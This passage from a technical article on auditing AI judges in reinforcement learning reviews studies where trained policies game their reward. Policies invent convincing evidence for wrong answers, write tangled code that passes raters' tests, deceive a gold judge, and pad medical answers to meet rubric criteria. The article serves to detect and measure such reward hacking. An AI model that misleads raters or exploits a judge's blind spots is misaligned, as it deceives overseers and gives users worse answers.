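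Random disagreement among raters widens the intervals without shifting the mean residual, but a difference between groups of raters shifts it. If harsher raters label the step-400 responses, that alone could produce a residual of −0.09. The same blinded raters should therefore label both checkpoints, even if labels from before training already exist.

Raters also shouldn't see the judge's scores. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors planted in those assessments. Labels collected this way would repeat some of the judge's mistakes and make its calibration look better than it is.

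### When the policy misleads people

The most serious problem is that training a policy may make people less accurate at judging its outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train policies on two tasks with known answers. For the first, policies answered questions about long passages, and the reward came from a model of human preferences, either general or specific to the task. For the second, policies wrote programs and were rewarded for passing two easy tests. People then had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, or ten minutes for a program.

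| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific preferences | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns use only problems that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same problems. The raters spent about as much time on the trained policies' outputs as on the others, or slightly more. Trained policies invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. An audit based on these human labels would have shown a clear improvement.

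In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. They report that the code cut the passages so short that the policy lacked the text it needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, and that the reward model never saw the passage. The policy had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound correct instead. When they repeated the general-preferences setting with full passages, a newer model and reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

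The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the policies in the other two settings. Their criticism makes the size of the effect in a well-designed training run very uncertain, but the raters in the original study did accept more wrong answers. The faulty set-up also resembles a real risk. A judge that scores medical advice without access to the evidence can reward only what sounds right, and a hurried human rater has much the same problem.

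Later work supports parts of this account. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded policies only for changing a receiver's belief. On one set of test cases with a stubborn receiver, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. That experiment rewarded persuasion directly, so it doesn't show how often a rubric judge would encourage the same behaviour. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a policy can easily increase.

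If training misleads people and the judge to the same degree, the transport test will pass. The auditor can check for this by measuring the raters' false-positive rate. The raters score 50 wrong responses from step 0 and 50 from step 400, all to questions with settled answers, without knowing which questions these are. If the share they accept rose from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' task-specific setting, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors. Detecting a smaller rise would take more responses. If the rate rises, the raters need more time, access to sources or more expertise, and the auditor should have them label both checkpoints again before relying on the residuals.

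## Errors that all the judges share and qualities the rubric omits

A policy can mislead a whole panel of judges as well as human raters. In the invented run, the panel's mean could have risen from 0.50 to 0.70 along with the training judge's, leaving no gap between them, while the responses got worse. One possible cause is a shared error, where the policy has learned something that misleads every judge. The other is an omission, where every judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out a quality that the policy has sacrificed. The two add up:

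score − quality = (score − perfect rubric score) + (perfect rubric score − quality)

The perfect rubric score is the score a judge would give if it never misapplied a criterion. Suppose that at step 400 the judges all average 0.70, the perfect rubric score is 0.62, and the responses deserve 0.45. Of the 0.25 overrating, 0.08 then comes from errors that all the judges share and 0.17 from qualities the rubric omits.

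### A policy that deceived the gold judge

Liu and colleagues give the clearest example of a shared error. They trained small judges, some of which reasoned before scoring, on about 164,000 examples that a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, had scored from 0 to 9. They then used the small judges to supply the rewards for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

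| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge before policy training | Did the gold judge's score for the policies end high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 0.88 | No |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | No |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 0.85 | No |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 0.86 | No |
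| 4 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning too | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning too | 0.89 | Yes |

Agreement here is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement. It hardly predicted whether the policies would exploit a judge. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the one in the second row, which the policies exploited.

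The policies in the last two rows also exploited their judges, but in a way that the gold judge rewarded too. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The experimenters read 100 responses from one of these policies and found the same deceptive strategy throughout. They repeatedly rewrote the gold judge's instructions, partly to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect the deception.

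The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, which has different prompts and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, within two points of OpenAI's o3 on both.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge benefits from learning the gold judge's reasoning. But a judge that closely imitates the gold judge has few errors of its own for a policy to exploit, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the two share. An auditor should therefore never use the model that the training judge learned from as the reference.

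The study doesn't show that a panel of judges from different companies would have failed too. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and the policies that started from Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard. But Kohli found that judges from different companies also make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the errors stayed correlated even with each vendor's more expensive model.

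Anybody who read a few of this policy's responses would have noticed the problem, but some shared errors are harder to see. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained medical policies with a judge from the Doubao family of models, then had other models check the responses against criteria that physicians had written and that training had not used. Training lowered the score on these criteria by 28.1 points out of 100 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the responses, but by only 8.2 when a second Doubao model did. The share of criteria that the second Doubao model passed and DeepSeek failed rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% afterwards. DeepSeek may be too harsh, but we would expect the disagreement to grow during training if the policy had learned to exploit errors common to both Doubao models.

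### When the judges follow an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for qualities the rubric omits by having the same three panel models judge with and without it. The panel compared responses from the starting policy and the final policy of the medical run that used the strong judge, on 500 prompts. It preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

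The judges without the rubric also scored five separate qualities from 1 to 7. The last column shows the changes when the researchers repeated the comparison on *HealthBench*.

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −0.27 |
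| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −0.24 |

Overall quality still fell with a stronger training judge, but by less. It fell 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and about 1 point in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong one.

To explain the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of something, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A writer who can list what a good answer should contain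 still can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

These rubrics are less shallow than the label "presence-based" makes them sound. About half of the total weight went to criteria that require a specific claim, such as the reason blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy, and meeting those takes some knowledge of the subject.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric preferred the starting policy on 57% of prompts, excluding ties. HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, which fits the explanation. But responses to those prompts also grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

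### From correlation to cause

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. As a policy met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, its response tended to get longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect showed no such relation, so the responses apparently contained more mistakes because they made more claims.

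The judges' instructions tied the factual correctness score to the number of errors, so the score can fall when responses make more claims, even if the error rate stays the same. One or two errors earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. At a 5% error rate, a response with 20 claims has one error and gets a 5, while a response with 60 claims has three errors and gets a 3. Three errors may well be worse for a patient than one, but the fall in the score doesn't show that the policy knows less medicine.

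*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the missing experiments by changing the reward and retraining. Each trained policy in this table started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria | Score on the prompts' own rubrics | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
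| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Credit only if every criterion in a group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum with one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

The added criterion required responses to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost, so its omission caused part of the decline. The test favored finding a recovery, because the new criterion covers nearly the same qualities as the physicians' criteria.

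But grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 points, so an incomplete list is not the whole explanation. In a weighted sum, a policy that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with reminders to rest and drink water. Those reminders earn much less when credit depends on a whole group of criteria. In science, though, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, and the researchers had to rewrite them to recover more.

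### Do judges without a rubric just prefer short answers?

The trained policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison wrote 5,778 characters per response, up from 2,086 before training. If the judges dislike long answers, their preference for the starting policy is weak evidence that its answers are better.

Language-model judges don't usually dislike long responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical judging, doubling a response's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the response. The longer responses may also have been better, so this is weak evidence that judges like length, but it is evidence against a general dislike of it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found strong preferences for longer responses in two judges, Gemma and Qwen,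 and almost none in a third, Skywork. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding directly on 50 pairs in which the longer response added words but no new facts. Claude marked the padding down slightly, but it still chose the complete response over a cut-off one 96% of the time.

However, instructions can give a judge a preference it lacks by default. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to score conciseness, count false claims, and rank a short accurate response above a long one with several errors. The judges had no prompt-specific rubric, but these instructions served as a general one, and it penalised what the trained policy had learned to do. An easy check would be to repeat the comparison without those instructions.

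Length alone doesn't explain the results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Responses of 6,800 characters scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, while responses of more than 10,000 characters from policies trained with other rewards scored around 35. Still, 6,800 characters is more than twice the starting length, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from much shorter answers.

The same paper shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two models compared responses without a rubric, under instructions that mentioned unnecessary length. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons in which each model preferred the starting policy.

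| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the same policies. When DeepSeek scored each quality separately, it marked at most 1% of the trained responses that it preferred as avoiding repetition and needless material, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting policy's responses. It evidently gave the extra completeness more weight than the padding, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. More AI judges can't settle a disagreement about what readers need. A real decline is likely in medicine, given the agreement between the two judges and the result on the physicians' criteria, but whether quality also declined in science remains an open question.

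### The human comparison that would decide it

Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts one criterion at a time, which doesn't test preferences between whole responses. In a direct test, physicians would see the starting and trained policies' responses to the same prompt, in random order and without the rubric, and choose which one a patient should receive. They would also compare the starting policy's response with a version of the trained policy's response cut to the same length but with its main advice intact.

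| Choice when the trained response is full length | Choice when it is shortened | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | The AI judges' preference was a matter of taste |
| Starting | Trained | The policy learned to pad good advice |
| Starting | Starting | The advice itself got worse |

The shortened version matters because experts' choices can follow length too. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared experts' rubric scores with their overall preferences, warns that those preferences partly reflected the link between length and quality in its material. It also found that choosing between two responses took about 40% as long as scoring with a rubric.

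If physicians preferred the starting policy as often as the AI judges did, about 22 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 194 prompts. Each pair needs several physicians. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians all agreed on only 55.2% of medical pairs. They agreed with one another more than with the users who had originally rated the responses, so ordinary users can't stand in for physicians on medical soundness. But worried parents can judge better than physicians whether they can find the important sentence in a long answer.

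A second group of physicians should carefully score the same responses with the rubric. If their scores match the panel's, the panel applied the rubric correctly and any decline comes from an omission. If they score the trained responses lower, the panel shares an error with the training judge. Without this group, the cause can remain unclear. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI grading of legal answers, describes a judge that had an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. It is unclear from those scores whether the judge misapplied the criteria or the criteria didn't cover the errors.

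### What the earlier tests show in each case

Most of the tests in the earlier sections look for disagreement between judges or for a change in one judge. An error that all the judges share, or an omission from the rubric, doesn't necessarily cause either.

| Test | Shared error | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score before training | Visible for listed patterns, if people or answer keys decide which responses are wrong | Invisible |
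| Anchor set for judge drift | Invisible | Invisible |
| Gap between training judge and panel | Invisible | Invisible |
| Exploitation rate | Background rate only | Background rate only |
| Self-internalization gap | Untested | Can look healthy |
| Differential item functioning | Similar in both judges' verdicts, or absent | Usually absent |
| Many-facet rater model | Counts as a rise in quality | Counts as a rise in quality |
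| Edited responses | Visible if the auditor edits the right feature | Visible if the edit damages the omitted quality |
| Human labels with the rubric | Visible unless the policy misleads people too | Invisible |
| Human comparison without the rubric | Visible unless the policy misleads people too | Visible |
| Answer keys | Visible where it produces wrong answers | Visible only if the omitted quality is correctness |

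In the medical run with the strong judge, only the comparison without the rubric suggested a problem. The panel's scores, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap all looked reassuring.

If the training judge's verdicts and the panel's verdicts show similar differential item functioning, human labels for the flagged criteria can show whether the policy really learned to meet them.

Editing answers and rescoring them is the easiest way to find a quality the rubric omits, and it lets a developer repair the rubric before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the starting policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3.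 Both effects were smaller than the 1.1-point change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning, so the judge barely registered the missing advice or the needless test.

The repaired rubric needs the same check, because the judge can misapply the new criterion too. The training judge marked the added criterion unmet in 54.0% of the starting policy's answers. Deleting the key sentence raised that rate only to 57.1%, while adding terms from the rubric raised it to 81.7%. The judge reacted mostly to extra material, so a policy could pass this criterion with a short answer that leaves out the essential advice.
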